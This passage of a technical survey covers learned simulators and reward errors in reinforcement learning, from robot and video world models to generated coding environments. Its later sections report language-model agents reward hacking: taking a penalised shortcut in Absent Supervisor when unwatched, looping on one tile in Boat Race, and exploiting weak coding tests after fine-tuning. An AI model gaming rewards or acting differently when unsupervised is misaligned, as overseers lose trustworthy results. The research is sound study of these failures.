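| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The temperature formula from the section on simulated users reduces a 5% chance of firing at some step to about one in six trillion. Strictly speaking, this row doesn't show a learned exploit, because almost any policy would score close to the maximum. Training therefore had nothing to select for, and the resulting agent did no better than random play.

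At a temperature of 1.15, the simulator was harder than the actual game, and the agent scored higher in the game than in training. LOGIGEN's simulated customer showed a similar pattern. Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature by testing the agents in the actual game, because scores in the simulator would not have revealed it.

### A walking robot and a recording without falls

Singh (2026) examined the Robotic World Model in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, with experiments that ended in November 2026. The model is a recent, published simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 powered joints. The policy sends each joint a target position 50 times a second. The simulator predicts the robot's next state from the last 32 states and commands. Each state consists of 45 numbers for the body's speed and tilt and the joints' angles, speeds and torques. A second network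 predicts foot contacts and whether the episode ends in a fall. For each policy update, the simulator runs on its own predictions for 100 steps, or two seconds.

The reward is a formula applied to the robot's state, and depends partly on how closely the robot matches its target walking speed. If the simulator predicts an upright robot moving at that speed, the formula correctly gives a high reward, even if the same commands would have tipped over a real robot. Any error therefore comes from the simulated states, not the reward formula.

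The developers released one trained simulator and one data file with 10,000 rows, or 200 seconds of walking. Singh found that the file contained ten episodes of the same trotting gait, with about twenty speed commands and no falls. Singh rebuilt the simulator, checked that it reproduced the released code's outputs exactly, and trained new copies on eight of the ten episodes, about 8,000 transitions. This is 0.13% of the 6 million transitions that the developers report using.

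Singh then trained policies inside the simulators with the developers' training code and tested them in MuJoCo, a conventional physics simulator, using a hand-built model of the robot. The developers' finished policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes there, so it was possible to pass the test. Singh did not test any policies on a physical robot, so "actual" results here are results in MuJoCo.

| Simulator used for training | Imagined return | Physics episodes with a fall | Distance from training data |
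|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2.07 | 10% | 1.9 |
| Rebuilt (three copies) | 3.79–5.13 | 100% | 6.6–7.9 |

The last column shows how far the policy's imagined states and commands were from the simulator's training data, scaled so that the developers' policy is 1. In the rebuilt simulators, at most one of 512 imagined episodes (0.2%) ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 physics episodes.

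The imagined returns can't be compared cleanly because the released simulator has five output heads and the training code lowers the reward when they disagree, whereas these rebuilt copies had one head and no such penalty. The fall rates don't have this problem. A developer who saw only the imagined episodes would have concluded that the robot almost never falls.

### Why accuracy on recordings missed the falls

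Singh tested the rebuilt simulators on episodes kept out of training, and they predicted these accurately, but neither these episodes nor the training episodes contained any falls. A network that always predicts "no fall" is right on all 10,000 rows of the recording, so accuracy on this data can't show whether a network has learned what causes a fall.

The test also used the recorded joint commands, which came from a policy that already walked well. A new policy chooses its own commands, and training favours the ones the simulator rewards, even when it rewards them wrongly. Only 12.8% of the speed commands used in policy training were close to any in the recording, so even a policy that stayed as close to the recording as possible would have had to move in ways the recording didn't cover.

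Learned simulators can also fail because their training data leaves out important situations, even before errors build up over an attempt. When Singh gave the rebuilt simulators the true history just before a fall in the physics model, they predicted a fall within the next 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. Their training data had no examples of how a fall begins. The Doom model's data had many failures but little competent play, because it came from random play that lasted about 210 steps on average, and nearly every recorded game must have ended in death.

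A simulator that is accurate one step ahead can still be inaccurate over many steps, even on familiar movements. Singh compared simulators trained to predict from true states with simulators trained on their own predictions. The first kind had 10% less error one step ahead but twice as much after 100 steps, because its training had never included its own errors. Similarly, removing 30% of a simulator's weights left it with 90% of its advantage over a forecast of "no change" at one step, but only 39% at 100 steps.

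Measuring error over longer stretches helps, but it didn't identify the simulators that produced walking policies. Singh generated 6 million transitions in the physics model, a quarter of them from earlier trained policies, many of which fell often, and trained new simulators from scratch. One of them predicted the physics more accurately than the released simulator at up to 100 steps:

| | Released simulator | Trained on 6 million transitions |
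|---|---|---|
| Error after 1 step | 0.122 | 0.087 |
| Error after 8 steps | 0.149 | 0.124 |
| Error after 100 steps | 0.354 | 0.280 |
| Error after 368 steps | 0.718 | 1.616 |
| Falls when the developers' policy runs inside it | 0% | 39% |

The last row comes from a simple check that Singh calls the walk test. The developers' policy can walk, so if it often falls in a simulator, that simulator must be wrong about something that matters for walking. The errors up to 100 steps don't reveal this problem.

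### What the released simulator did differently

The distance figures suggest that the released simulator succeeded because the policy trained in it stayed much closer to familiar states, where an inability to predict falls does less damage. The simulator missed all 8 of that policy's falls, so recognising falls does not explain its success.

The disagreement penalty may have kept the policy there, but it was not enough by itself. Singh rebuilt the simulator with five heads and trained it on the same small recording. Of the two policies trained in this simulator, one stood still and the other fell in every episode. The released simulator had also been trained on far more data, by a process nobody outside the original team can inspect.

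More data did not solve the problem either. In a simulator trained for half as long on the 6 million transitions, the policy learned to end its imagined episodes as soon as possible, because the disagreement penalty outweighed any reward it could get by walking. The average episode shrank from 228 steps to 1. Singh later found that the training of these simulators had scaled the state incorrectly and covered too little of the data, so the experiment doesn't show how much good recordings of falls would help.

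In the final experiment, Singh fine-tuned the released simulator on data from the physics model and saved copies during training. All 18 tested copies predicted the physics better than the original at one and eight steps ahead, but 13 no longer produced walking policies. At the original learning rate, 20 update steps were enough to cause this. The three copies with the lowest eight-step error were among the 13.

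Across the 18 copies and the original, the walk test's results had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with how well the trained policies walked, compared with about −0.4 for accuracy at eight steps. This was a secondary result, and the experiment's main statistical tests were inconclusive. The 18 copies all came from the same original, so the walk test may only measure how much each one differs from it. The test also requires a trusted policy, which a team building its first simulator may not have.

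The measure of success also needed correction. Singh first ranked simulators by the total reward their policies earned in the physics model. Policies from the two most damaged simulators came third and fourth of nine because they stood still and never fell. The replacement, a walking score, gives each step

exp( −(squared speed error + squared turning error) / 0.25 )

and zero for every step after a fall. Standing still scores 0.069 on average and the developers' policy 0.942. Even the best policies from the released simulator averaged only about 0.6, and later ones fell in 31% to 45% of episodes, since Singh's 2017 laptop could manage only 500 updates per policy.

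The test could also have caused some of the failures. Its physics model differs from the one that produced the original recording, and a policy with poor balance might fall in one and not the other. This is unlikely to explain why the rebuilt simulators' policies fell in every episode, but it might explain some of the smaller differences.

### Robot arms in generated video

Robot arms increasingly run on *vision-language-action* policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands. A video model can generate the images that would follow each movement, so these policies can be trained without a robot. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li et al., 2026) points out that a plausible video is of limited use for control if it isn't consistent with the robot's actions.

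*World-Env* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned simulator for a robot arm. After each action, the system calculates the arm's new position using ordinary geometry, and a video model generates the next image from that position and earlier images. The reward model is LLaVA, a general model for text and images, with a small trained layer on top that estimates the probability that the task is complete. Once the estimate exceeds 0.5, the attempt ends and the estimate becomes the reward.

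The tests used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms with four sets of ten tasks. After learning to imitate five demonstrations per task, the policy succeeded in 74.9% of attempts. Training in generated video raised this to 79.6%. A rival method trained in the LIBERO simulator itself reached about 79.2%, so replacing the simulator with video seems to have made little difference to the success rate. But Xiao and colleagues had used the simulator to collect attempts for training the video model and the judge, so their method still depended on it.

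They also tested four tasks on a real arm:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the table | 20% | 30% |
| Put away the green toy | 30% | 50% |
| Put away the red toy | 30% | 40% |
| Put away the orange toy | 20% | 50% |

Success rates rose on all four tasks, which is better evidence of transfer than any result in the physics simulators. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts. If there were ten per task, the total rose from 10 to 17 successes in 40 attempts, a difference that chance could plausibly produce.

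Xiao and colleagues do not compare imagined success with actual success, which they could have done by, for example, replaying simulated attempts in LIBERO. They tested the judge separately, and its published scores are consistent with a set of 40 videos on which it accepted 2 of 26 failures and missed 1 of 14 successes. These error rates are low, but Xiao and colleagues chose the 0.5 threshold using the same results and don't say whether the videos were recorded or generated. In training, the judge checks an attempt after every action, so an image sequence that looks finished only for a moment can earn the reward.

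### How a video model draws a success that would not happen

Suppose a robot arm has to lift a cup but closes its gripper two centimetres to the left of it. On a real table, the gripper closes on air. A video model trained only on successful attempts may show the cup rising anyway. In every recording it was trained on, a gripper that closed near a cup ended up holding it, so a model that draws the cup rising whenever the gripper closes nearby fits the recordings as well as one that takes the exact position into account.

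The judge then receives images of a lifted cup and correctly scores them as a success, so a better judge would not help. If all the attempts in a group miss slightly and the video model shows each one succeeding, they earn similar rewards, and training does almost nothing to make the policy aim more precisely. A few recorded failures help only if they resemble the policy's own. Recordings in which the arm never reaches the cup contain little information about near misses.

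Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of the training data by removing the attempts collected in the simulator, which left only successful human demonstrations. They combined each version of the video model with two judges. The percentages are averages over the four sets of LIBERO tasks:

| Video model trained on | Untrained judge | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 64.8% | 65.9% |
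| Successes and failures | 71.2% | 79.6% |

Training the judge added 8 points with the better video model but only 1 point with the other. With the trained judge, the additional recordings added almost 14 points. The 65.9% is 9 points below the policy's score before reinforcement learning, so training with the successes-only model may have made the policy worse. But Xiao and colleagues don't state when attempts ended in this test. The score of the policy before reinforcement learning drops to 63.1% if nothing stops it after it has finished, because it can knock over what it has just put in place.

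The researchers attribute the difference to poor predictions of what happens to objects after imprecise movements. They did not count how often the video model generated false successes, so the mechanism in the cup example is likely but unmeasured. Image quality alone seems to matter less. Adding random noise to the generated images lowered the score on one set of tasks from 87.6% to 85.4%, while training the video model only on successes lowered it to 74.4%.

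*WMPO* (2025) trains vision-language-action policies entirely inside a world model that generates full images, and criticises earlier models with compact states as too abstract. Images preserve details that a compact state may lose, such as a small gap between gripper and cup, but this detail helps only if the world model shows a gap when the action would leave one. *WMPO* adds a step called "policy behavior alignment" to make this kind of training work.

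### Rewarding resemblance to a demonstration

The reward can also come from a fixed formula applied to the generated images. Li, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-RFT*, start from an image in a recorded successful attempt, have the policy propose a short sequence of actions, and generate the images that would follow. The reward is higher the more closely these match the recorded ones:

R = −Σ [ λ₁ · (pixel difference) + λ₂ · (perceptual difference) ]

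The sum runs over the images, the two λs are weights, and a neural network trained to judge similarity calculates the perceptual difference. Li and colleagues call this a "verified reward", although no step checks whether the task was completed.

The formula is also an imperfect measure of task success. If the cup covers 1% of the image and the arm 10%, leaving the cup on the table changes far fewer pixels than putting the arm in the wrong place, though the perceptual term may correct some of this imbalance. The policy can therefore earn most of the reward by moving like the demonstrator, whether or not it picks up the cup. A different but equally good way of doing the task would score worse. If the gripper misses the cup but the video model draws the cup in the gripper, the images match the demonstration and the formula rewards the failed grasp.

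The design limits the damage by starting each short sequence from a recorded image, so the policy can't drift as far as the ANYmal policies did, and by adding a small penalty for departing from the demonstrated actions. Li and colleagues report that after fewer than 400 updates on LIBERO, the policy beat a supervised baseline trained for 150,000. LIBERO's own software determines success, so this test is independent of the video model.

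Their test of the video model is less informative. They gave it recorded actions and found that its images closely matched the recorded ones, with a mean squared pixel error of 0.0039. Like the held-out walking episodes, this test measures accuracy in situations a competent policy has already reached. It doesn't measure whether the model would show a miss when the new policy misses, or how often imagined and actual success agree.

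### Training the video model with a learned judge

In the systems above, the video model stays fixed while the robot's policy learns. *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the video model with reinforcement learning. The model receives a starting image and a written task, generates several videos of a robot doing the task, and learns from a judge's scores with a variant of GRPO. The video model is therefore the policy, and no robot acts on the result.

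Li and colleagues first tried two existing video scorers and found four ways poor videos avoided low scores. Blur or an obstructing object hid the mistake, the robot hardly moved, the background became simpler, or objects moved in physically impossible ways. The researchers describe this as reward hacking, but the scores stayed within a narrow range during training, and two of the four published examples scored only about 3 out of 5. The results show that the scorers have weaknesses training could exploit, but they are less clear evidence that training did exploit them.

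Their replacement is a multimodal language model with tools. It first describes 32 images from the video without knowing the task, so that the instruction can't influence what it reports. Then it lists what the task requires, compares this with its description, and re-examines doubtful moments with the help of a program that tracks motion. Fixed rules turn its judgments of task completion (T), physical plausibility (P) and visual quality (V) into a reward:

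R = (0.70·T + 0.20·P + 0.10·V) · (0.5 + 0.5·P)

A separate rule sets the reward to zero if the task clearly failed or the video doesn't show enough to tell. Without this rule, a flawless-looking video of a failed task (T = 0, P = V = 1) would earn 0.30, while a clear video of partial progress with serious physical errors (T = 0.45, P = 0.25, V = 1) earns 0.29. Training would then slightly favour the failed task.

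The complete system gave a positive reward to none of the 60 test videos that showed a failure or hid the outcome when it used one language model, and to 3 when it used another. Without the rule, the numbers were 48 and 51. The two older scorers gave all 60 a positive score, but this comparison exaggerates their faults because their scales rarely produce a zero, and GRPO depends on whether a failure outscores a success, not on whether its score is above zero.

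Other features of the test favour the new judge. An automatic system supplied the reference labels, and Li and colleagues revised the judge's prompts and rules through 16 versions using the test videos. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other videos.

Training with the new judge improved three video models on PAI-Bench, a benchmark in which a language model answers questions about the generated videos. The models gained 0.8, 3.1 and 2.9 percentage points, or about 7, 28 and 26 more correct answers out of 913. Li and colleagues did not repeat the same training with a different judge, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the judge.

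A higher score of this kind could even make a video model less suitable as a simulator. The reward favours videos in which the robot completes the task, and the model receives a written task instead of motor commands. Such videos may help illustrate a plan, but a simulator for policy training has to show the gripper closing on air when the policy misses the cup. Li and colleagues say that video benchmarks alone do not establish that robot control would improve.

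## Environments written as code, with rewards checked on their state

A language model can write an environment once, as a program with a database, and developers can then run that program for every attempt. A booking tool in such an environment looks up the number of free seats, and a checker can read the bookings table afterwards instead of relying on the transcript. LOGIGEN's customer-service tasks work this way, except for their simulated customers. By contrast, video models and o4-mini generate each response afresh, so a video model may show a cup rising from a gripper that missed it, and o4-mini may confirm a meeting that the real calendar would reject.

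Writing the environment in code isn't always practical, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* gives search engines as an example of a domain where it is not.

### From website names to a thousand applications

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, had GPT-5 write 1,000 environments. The pipeline starts from 100 popular website names, which GPT-5 expands into 1,000 scenarios, such as an online shop or a veterinary practice. Filters remove near-duplicates and sites that mainly publish content, such as news, because the later steps need applications that create and change records. GPT-5 then builds each application in five steps:

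1. It writes ten tasks, such as cancelling an order. Each must be possible with tools alone, and each assumes that the user has already logged in.
2. It designs the database tables that those tasks need. Cancelling an order, for example, requires an orders table with a status column.
3. It fills the tables with sample records, so that there is an order to cancel.
4. It specifies the tools, with their inputs and outputs, and then writes the Python code behind them.
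5. For each task it writes a checker, a function that compares the database before and after an attempt and reports the relevant changes.

The pipeline runs the generated code and sends any error messages back to GPT-5 for correction, up to five times. The average environment has 35 tools, 18 or 19 tables and about 2,000 lines of code. Generating 100 environments cost about $57.

GPT-5.1 reviewed 100 of the environments, found at least one bug in 74% of them, and judged 14% of the tasks impossible to complete. When people inspected the bugs, they found that 44% came from unusual inputs that the code didn't handle. These bugs are transition errors. Code usually behaves the same way each time it runs, so a bug in the agent's favour would give it undeserved reward every time the agent triggered it. Only about 4% of training attempts hit a runtime error, but that figure doesn't include bugs that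 silently store the wrong value.

### What the database adds to the judge

GPT-5 judges each attempt from the checker's report and the full trajectory. The reward is 1 if the agent completed the task, 0.1 if it completed part of it, and 0 if it failed because of its own error or the environment's. A badly formatted tool call ends the attempt with a reward of −1.

Wang and colleagues give examples of each source of evidence correcting the other. In one attempt, a tool error misled the agent into creating a duplicate of an event and adding a session to the duplicate. The later calls all succeeded, so the transcript looked fine, but the checker found that the original event had not changed. In another attempt, the database was identical before and after. The checker alone would have scored this as a failure, but the transcript showed that the request had succeeded without needing a change.

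The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GRPO on 526 of the environments. They compared three ways of computing the reward, and also trained models on the same tasks and tools with GPT-5 simulating the responses. The tests were BFCLv3, which measures how well a model calls functions, τ²-Bench, and MCP-Universe, which connects agents to real services for maps, financial data and web search. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect agents to tools.) Scores are percentages:

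| Test and model size | Untrained | GPT-5 simulates | Code, judge alone | Code, checker alone | Code, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3, 4B | 54.9 | 55.5 | 51.9 | 55.7 | 64.5 |
| BFCLv3, 8B | 53.8 | 52.5 | 55.5 | 60.0 | 65.9 |
| BFCLv3, 14B | 61.3 | 67.7 | 65.4 | 65.0 | 70.2 |
| τ²-Bench, 4B | 15.8 | 13.7 | 15.7 | 14.9 | 22.6 |
| τ²-Bench, 8B | 26.4 | 31.3 | 26.4 | 29.6 | 33.5 |
| τ²-Bench, 14B | 36.7 | 31.4 | 31.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 |
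| MCP-Universe, 4B | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.7 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| MCP-Universe, 8B | 6.7 | 6.1 | 10.6 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| MCP-Universe, 14B | 8.4 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 12.3 |

The complete system beat the simulated environments in all nine comparisons, but its smallest lead on MCP-Universe appears to be a single task, since the scores there fit a set of 179 tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that consistent states give a more stable learning signal than generated responses.

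The middle columns suggest a different explanation. When the judge saw only the transcript, training in running code did better than training with GPT-5's simulation in four comparisons, worse in four and the same in one. A simulated environment has no database to compare, so its judge presumably saw only the transcript too. On these figures, consistent responses alone brought no clear benefit, and the advantage appeared only when the judge could also see what had changed in the database. The checker alone scored higher than the judge alone in only three of the nine comparisons, although the paper describes it as an improvement.

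Other choices mattered as much as the environment. With its full history instead of a shortened one in both training and testing, the 4B model scored 55.4% on BFCLv3, hardly better than before training. Training it on only 10 environments made it much worse than the untrained model, but scores rose again with 100 and 526. An 8B model trained on EnvScaler, a rival set of 191 coded environments, scored higher on τ²-Bench (39.4%) but fell to 36.8% on BFCLv3. The researchers suggest that EnvScaler's source tasks may overlap with τ²-Bench.

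### Tests that a generated task must pass

Because these environments contain bugs, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) look for bad tasks and checkers before training begins by having agents attempt every task. Their system, WildAWM, described in *Agent World Model in the Wild*, generates whole personal computers instead of single applications. A coding agent invents a person, such as a food truck owner, and adds one day of emails, files, purchases and appointments at a time. Each day's changes are written as a program, and the system keeps them only if running the program twice gives identical results.

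Each task requires the agent to use websites, MCP services and the command line. In one, an audio-visual technician needs a surge protector for a display in a sports bar. The agent must find the client's approval in a chat, use a script to compare the specifications in three files, put the right product in a shopping cart, write a note and message a colleague. Two products have the same specifications, and only their photographs show which one fits the request.

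Six attempts supply the evidence for accepting a task. They come from a pool of 18 agents, made by combining three open models with six agent programs, and half of the attempts include a hint. The task then has to pass five tests:

| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Agreement | The checker, a model reading the evidence and an agent inspecting the computer give the same verdict on all six attempts |
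| Untouched state | The checker reports failure if nobody has done anything |
| Solvability | At least one attempt succeeds, using all three kinds of interface |
| Difficulty | At least one of the three attempts without a hint fails |
| Pressure | An agent judge, told that its verdict is wrong, re-examines the evidence and keeps the verdict |

If a task fails, the generator gets the evidence and can revise the task or its checker. About 53% of candidates eventually passed, which left 341 environment-task pairs. On 100 randomly chosen attempts, the checkers agreed with the majority of a panel of model judges 95% of the time. The panel included GLM-5.2, which wrote the checkers, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each agreed with the checkers on 92% of the attempts.

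To see whether the tests improve the data, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time and fine-tuned a 4B model on successful attempts at the resulting tasks. The model averaged 29.5 on three outside benchmarks before fine-tuning, 35.3 after fine-tuning with all five tests in place, and between 28.8 and 33.7 with one missing. Removing the agreement test lowered the average most. But on OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, the model fine-tuned with all five tests in place scored a point lower than it had before fine-tuning.

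### WildAWM on eight outside benchmarks

In the main experiment, two Qwen models were first trained to imitate GLM-5.2's successful attempts at 100 of the tasks, then trained by reinforcement learning on 208 others. The reward came only from the checkers, each of which tests a set of separate conditions. An attempt earns 1 if it meets all the conditions and 0.1 times the share it meets if it meets only some, so meeting three out of four earns 0.075. A formatting error earns −1.

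| Benchmark | 35B before | 35B after | 4B before | 4B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 69.6 | 80.8 | 26.4 | 45.7 |
| WebArena | 53.5 | 67.3 | 30.1 | 39.8 |
| QwenClawBench | 57.9 | 61.4 | 44.1 | 48.4 |
| ClawEval | 38.0 | 54.7 | 26.7 | 36.7 |
| CUA-Gym | 53.7 | 66.0 | 21.4 | 37.4 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 33.2 | 49.2 | 18.2 | 22.5 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 13.2 | 21.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 23.6 | 26.3 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
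| Average | 42.8 | 53.4 | 21.8 | 30.0 |

Both models improved on all eight, by averages of 10.6 and 8.2 points. Online-Mind2Web gives the best evidence of real success because its tasks run on live websites, though a language model judges the results.

Much of the improvement came from imitation. Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage raised the 35B model's average to 48.1, about half the full gain. Wang and colleagues also divided the outside tasks into four groups by difficulty. In the group where training helped most, reinforcement learning accounted for 5.0 of the 19.9 points gained. Reinforcement learning lasted at most 64 steps, so these results give only limited evidence about a policy that trains against the same checkers for much longer.

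### Copies of four real websites

In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a coded environment resembles the real one. They built working copies of Allrecipes, Apple's website, Hugging Face and GitHub, trained an agent in the copies and tested it on the live sites. To make each copy, they recorded people using the site and gave the recordings to a coding agent, which wrote the pages, server and database. People then reviewed the copy, usually three to five times, and the coding agent added what was missing.

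An agent based on GPT-5.4 attempted tasks in the copies, and a 9B Qwen3.5 model learned to imitate the attempts that passed several checks. The control model learned only from a small amount of data from other sites, enough to operate a browser in the required format. Success rates on the live sites were:

| Website | Control | With the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| Apple | 68.8% | 81.3% |
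| Hugging Face | 59.5% | 73.0% |
| GitHub | 75.6% | 85.4% |
| Combined | 73.4% | 83.4% |

The percentages are consistent with a set of 150 tasks, which would make the improvement 15 tasks. The improvement appeared on all four sites, despite differences in layout, advertisements and loading times. But the second model had more training data than the control, so some of the gain may come from extra practice with browsers in general. A control trained on the same amount of data from unrelated sites would separate the two effects.

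The experiment tests how faithful the copies are, not how well they resist exploitation. The model learned by imitating finished attempts and received no reward for actions it discovered itself. If a copied shop accepted an empty payment form, the model would learn to use that fault only if GPT-5.4 had used it first. Reinforcement learning would reinforce the shortcut as soon as the model found it in one attempt in a group.

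### A refund without entitlement

Software that works correctly doesn't guarantee a correct reward. Suppose a generated shop allows refunds up to 30 days after delivery. One task is to refund order 1182, which cost $60, and its checker passes if the refunds table contains a row for order 1182 with the amount 60. But in the sample data the order was delivered 45 days ago, and the model-written checker doesn't test the date. The tools work and the checker reads the table correctly, yet an agent that looks up the date and declines the refund scores 0, while one that issues it without checking scores 1.

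If 30% of the refund tasks have this fault, an agent that always checks the date handles every customer correctly but scores 70%, while one that never checks scores 100% but handles only 70% of customers correctly. Training therefore favours the agent that never checks.

Adding the 30-day condition to the checker helps, but the agent may still be able to get around it. If the agent has a tool for correcting delivery dates, it can change the date and then issue the refund, and a checker that reads only the final database will treat the order as eligible. The checker has to read the date from the copy saved before the attempt and confirm that nothing changed apart from the refund. Awadallah and colleagues use a similar check in six other synthetic sites, where a program lists every changed row and a language model decides whether those are exactly the changes the task called for. No query can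 check facts that the database doesn't record, such as whether a product arrived broken, as a customer claims.

WildAWM's tests might not catch the original fault. The untouched database contains no refund, so the checker correctly reports failure there. Agents can complete the task, and some will fail it, so their results might not reveal the fault either. The judges would disagree with the checker only if one of them looked up the refund rule, and their grading guide comes from the same generator as the checker. Running a checker avoids the errors that SWE-World's reward model could make in predicting test results, but it doesn't test conditions that the checker leaves out.

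The selection of tasks can cause a similar problem even if every checker is right. If every customer in the training tasks is entitled to a refund, careful and careless agents score the same, and neither practices refusing. Agent World Model's tasks leave out situations that call for a refusal, and its formatting rule rewards tool use. After training, its 8B model's score fell from 76.4% to 70.8% on the part of BFCLv3 that tests resistance to hallucination. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the formatting rule.

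### Gridworlds with exact rules and a wrong reward

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied reward error in environments with no transition error. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid games from 2017, into text for language models. A program computes each move exactly, and the same games are used for training and testing. In some of the games, the agent receives an *observed* reward, and the researchers separately record a *hidden* reward that measures what the designer wanted. In the report's earlier notation, the observed reward is P_s, the hidden reward is Q_s, and the difference between environments, Q_s − Q_r, is zero.

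In the Boat Race, the agent earns observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while the hidden reward measures progress around the track. The agent can keep earning observed reward by stepping on and off one arrow without completing a lap. In Absent Supervisor, a short path crosses a tile where the agent loses points only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden reward penalises crossing it either way.

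Even without training in the games, some models had observed scores much higher than their hidden scores. In Absent Supervisor, GPT-5-mini averaged an observed score of 28.1 and a hidden score of 13.4. These scores reflect both reward hacking and misunderstanding, because the prompts didn't state the goal. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden score in the Boat Race rose from −9.1 to 22.0 when the prompt told it to complete laps. Misunderstanding can also look like good behaviour. In a game that tests whether agents avoid being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a near-perfect hidden score because it mistook the tile that can switch it off for an item to collect.

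The training experiments are clearer. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. Before training, all the models scored near the minimum and had no such gap between the two rewards. The last row of the table shows a larger, untrained model for comparison.

| Game and model | Observed | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7B (two of three runs) | about 25 | about 10 |
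| Absent Supervisor, 14B | about 40 | about 25 |
| Boat Race, 7B and 14B | about 22 | about 0 |
| Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, untrained | 24.1 | 48.4 |

In Absent Supervisor, the hidden score rose with the observed one, so these models got better at the game while also learning the forbidden shortcut. In the Boat Race, they learned to step back and forth on one arrow.

Several changes to training failed to remove the gap. Larger models still learned the same exploits. A variant of GRPO that scores individual steps made no difference in Absent Supervisor, and neither did showing the agent its last ten moves instead of two. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut. A small bonus for varied output had no effect on the exploits, and a bonus ten times as large made the model incoherent.

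The rewards may explain this failure more simply than Çağatan and Zhao's account, which calls it an exploration failure, where a competent model settles on the first strategy that earns reward and never finds the safe one. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps almost perfectly and earned 24.1 in observed reward, hardly more than the 22 or so from stepping back and forth, so an agent that discovered laps would have had little incentive to continue with them. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut takes fewer steps and carries no penalty when the supervisor is away, so the safe path earns less observed reward even once the agent knows about it. Better exploration helps an agent find the behaviour that earns the most reward, but here the wrong behaviour earned more than the right one or almost as much.

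Two games with a correct reward support this distinction. In one, where the lava's position differs between training and testing, models of all sizes learned to reach the goal. In the other, the smaller models mistook water for the goal and walked into it, which ended the game early and avoided the penalty for wandering. This was an exploration failure, and one of the 14B runs did reach the goal.

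### Coding tests with known weaknesses

A flawed checker doesn't always lead to reward hacking. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with deliberately weak tests, covering 26 kinds of weakness. Each problem also has a secure test that the agent isn't rewarded for passing, and the difference between the two scores measures reward error directly.

Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit the weak tests very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one training run, the gap between the two scores grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Part of that gap came from honest attempts whose bugs the weak tests missed. The models apparently seldom tried exploits, so GRPO had few to reinforce.

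EleutherAI then fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded about 35% of the time. When not asked to, GPT-OSS still exploited the tests in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. Both models had learned from examples chosen for them, so the result doesn't show how quickly GPT-OSS would discover such exploits through reinforcement learning.

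## Methods for limiting exploitation

Developers can repair a checker once they know what it misses, but the policy may learn to exploit the fault before they find it. Some methods reduce this risk by keeping the policy away from situations where the simulator or the reward may be wrong. Others search for the errors or measure the damage.

### Penalising uncertain predictions

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from recorded attempts, without further interaction with the environment. One approach is to train a simulator on the recordings and then train the policy inside it. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020) lowers the simulated reward wherever the simulator's predictions of what happens next are uncertain.

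They derive the penalty from the effect of transition errors. Let T be the real environment, T′ the simulator, and V(s) the total that the policy would earn on average in the real environment from state s onwards. If the simulator chose only the next state and reality took over afterwards, the expected total would be wrong by

G(s, a) = E[V(s′) under T′] − E[V(s′) under T]

Replacing real transitions with simulated ones, one step at a time, and adding up the changes gives the whole gap:

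J_T′(π) − J_T(π) = E_sim[ Σ γ^(t+1) · G(s_t, a_t) ]

E_sim is the average over simulated attempts, and t counts the steps from 0. Subtracting γG from each simulated reward would therefore give the policy's real total. Nobody knows G, because it depends on V. But if V always lies between 0 and V_max, a simulator that puts a share u of the probability on the wrong next states can't change the average of V by more than V_max·u. Subtracting this worst case gives the penalised reward

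R̃(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ·u(s, a), with λ = γ·V_max

As long as the error estimate u never understates the simulator's error, a policy's total penalised reward in the simulator cannot exceed its total real reward. Yu and colleagues also prove that the best policy under the penalised reward R̃ does almost as well in reality as any policy that stays where u is small. The policy that made the recordings should be one of these, so the trained policy should do at least roughly as well as it did.

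With λ = 2, an action with a predicted reward of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.3 is worth 0.9 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.3. An action with a predicted reward of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.05 is worth 0.5, so training now favours the safer action. For rewards of up to 1 per step, the formula gives λ = h − 1, where h is the effective horizon, so λ = 2 suits a horizon of three steps. At a horizon of 30, λ would be 29, and an uncertainty of 0.035 would cancel the largest possible reward. In practice, Yu and colleagues let the user choose λ.

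*MOReL* (2020) ends the attempt instead. An action that is too uncertain earns a large penalty, −κ, and leads to an added state called HALT, which the policy can't leave. All other actions keep their ordinary reward. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that an action is too uncertain if the predictions of several separately trained models (an *ensemble*) differ by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2 in the example above, the riskier action would end the attempt and the safer one would keep its full reward of 0.6. Yu and colleagues note that a gradual penalty, unlike a halt, lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

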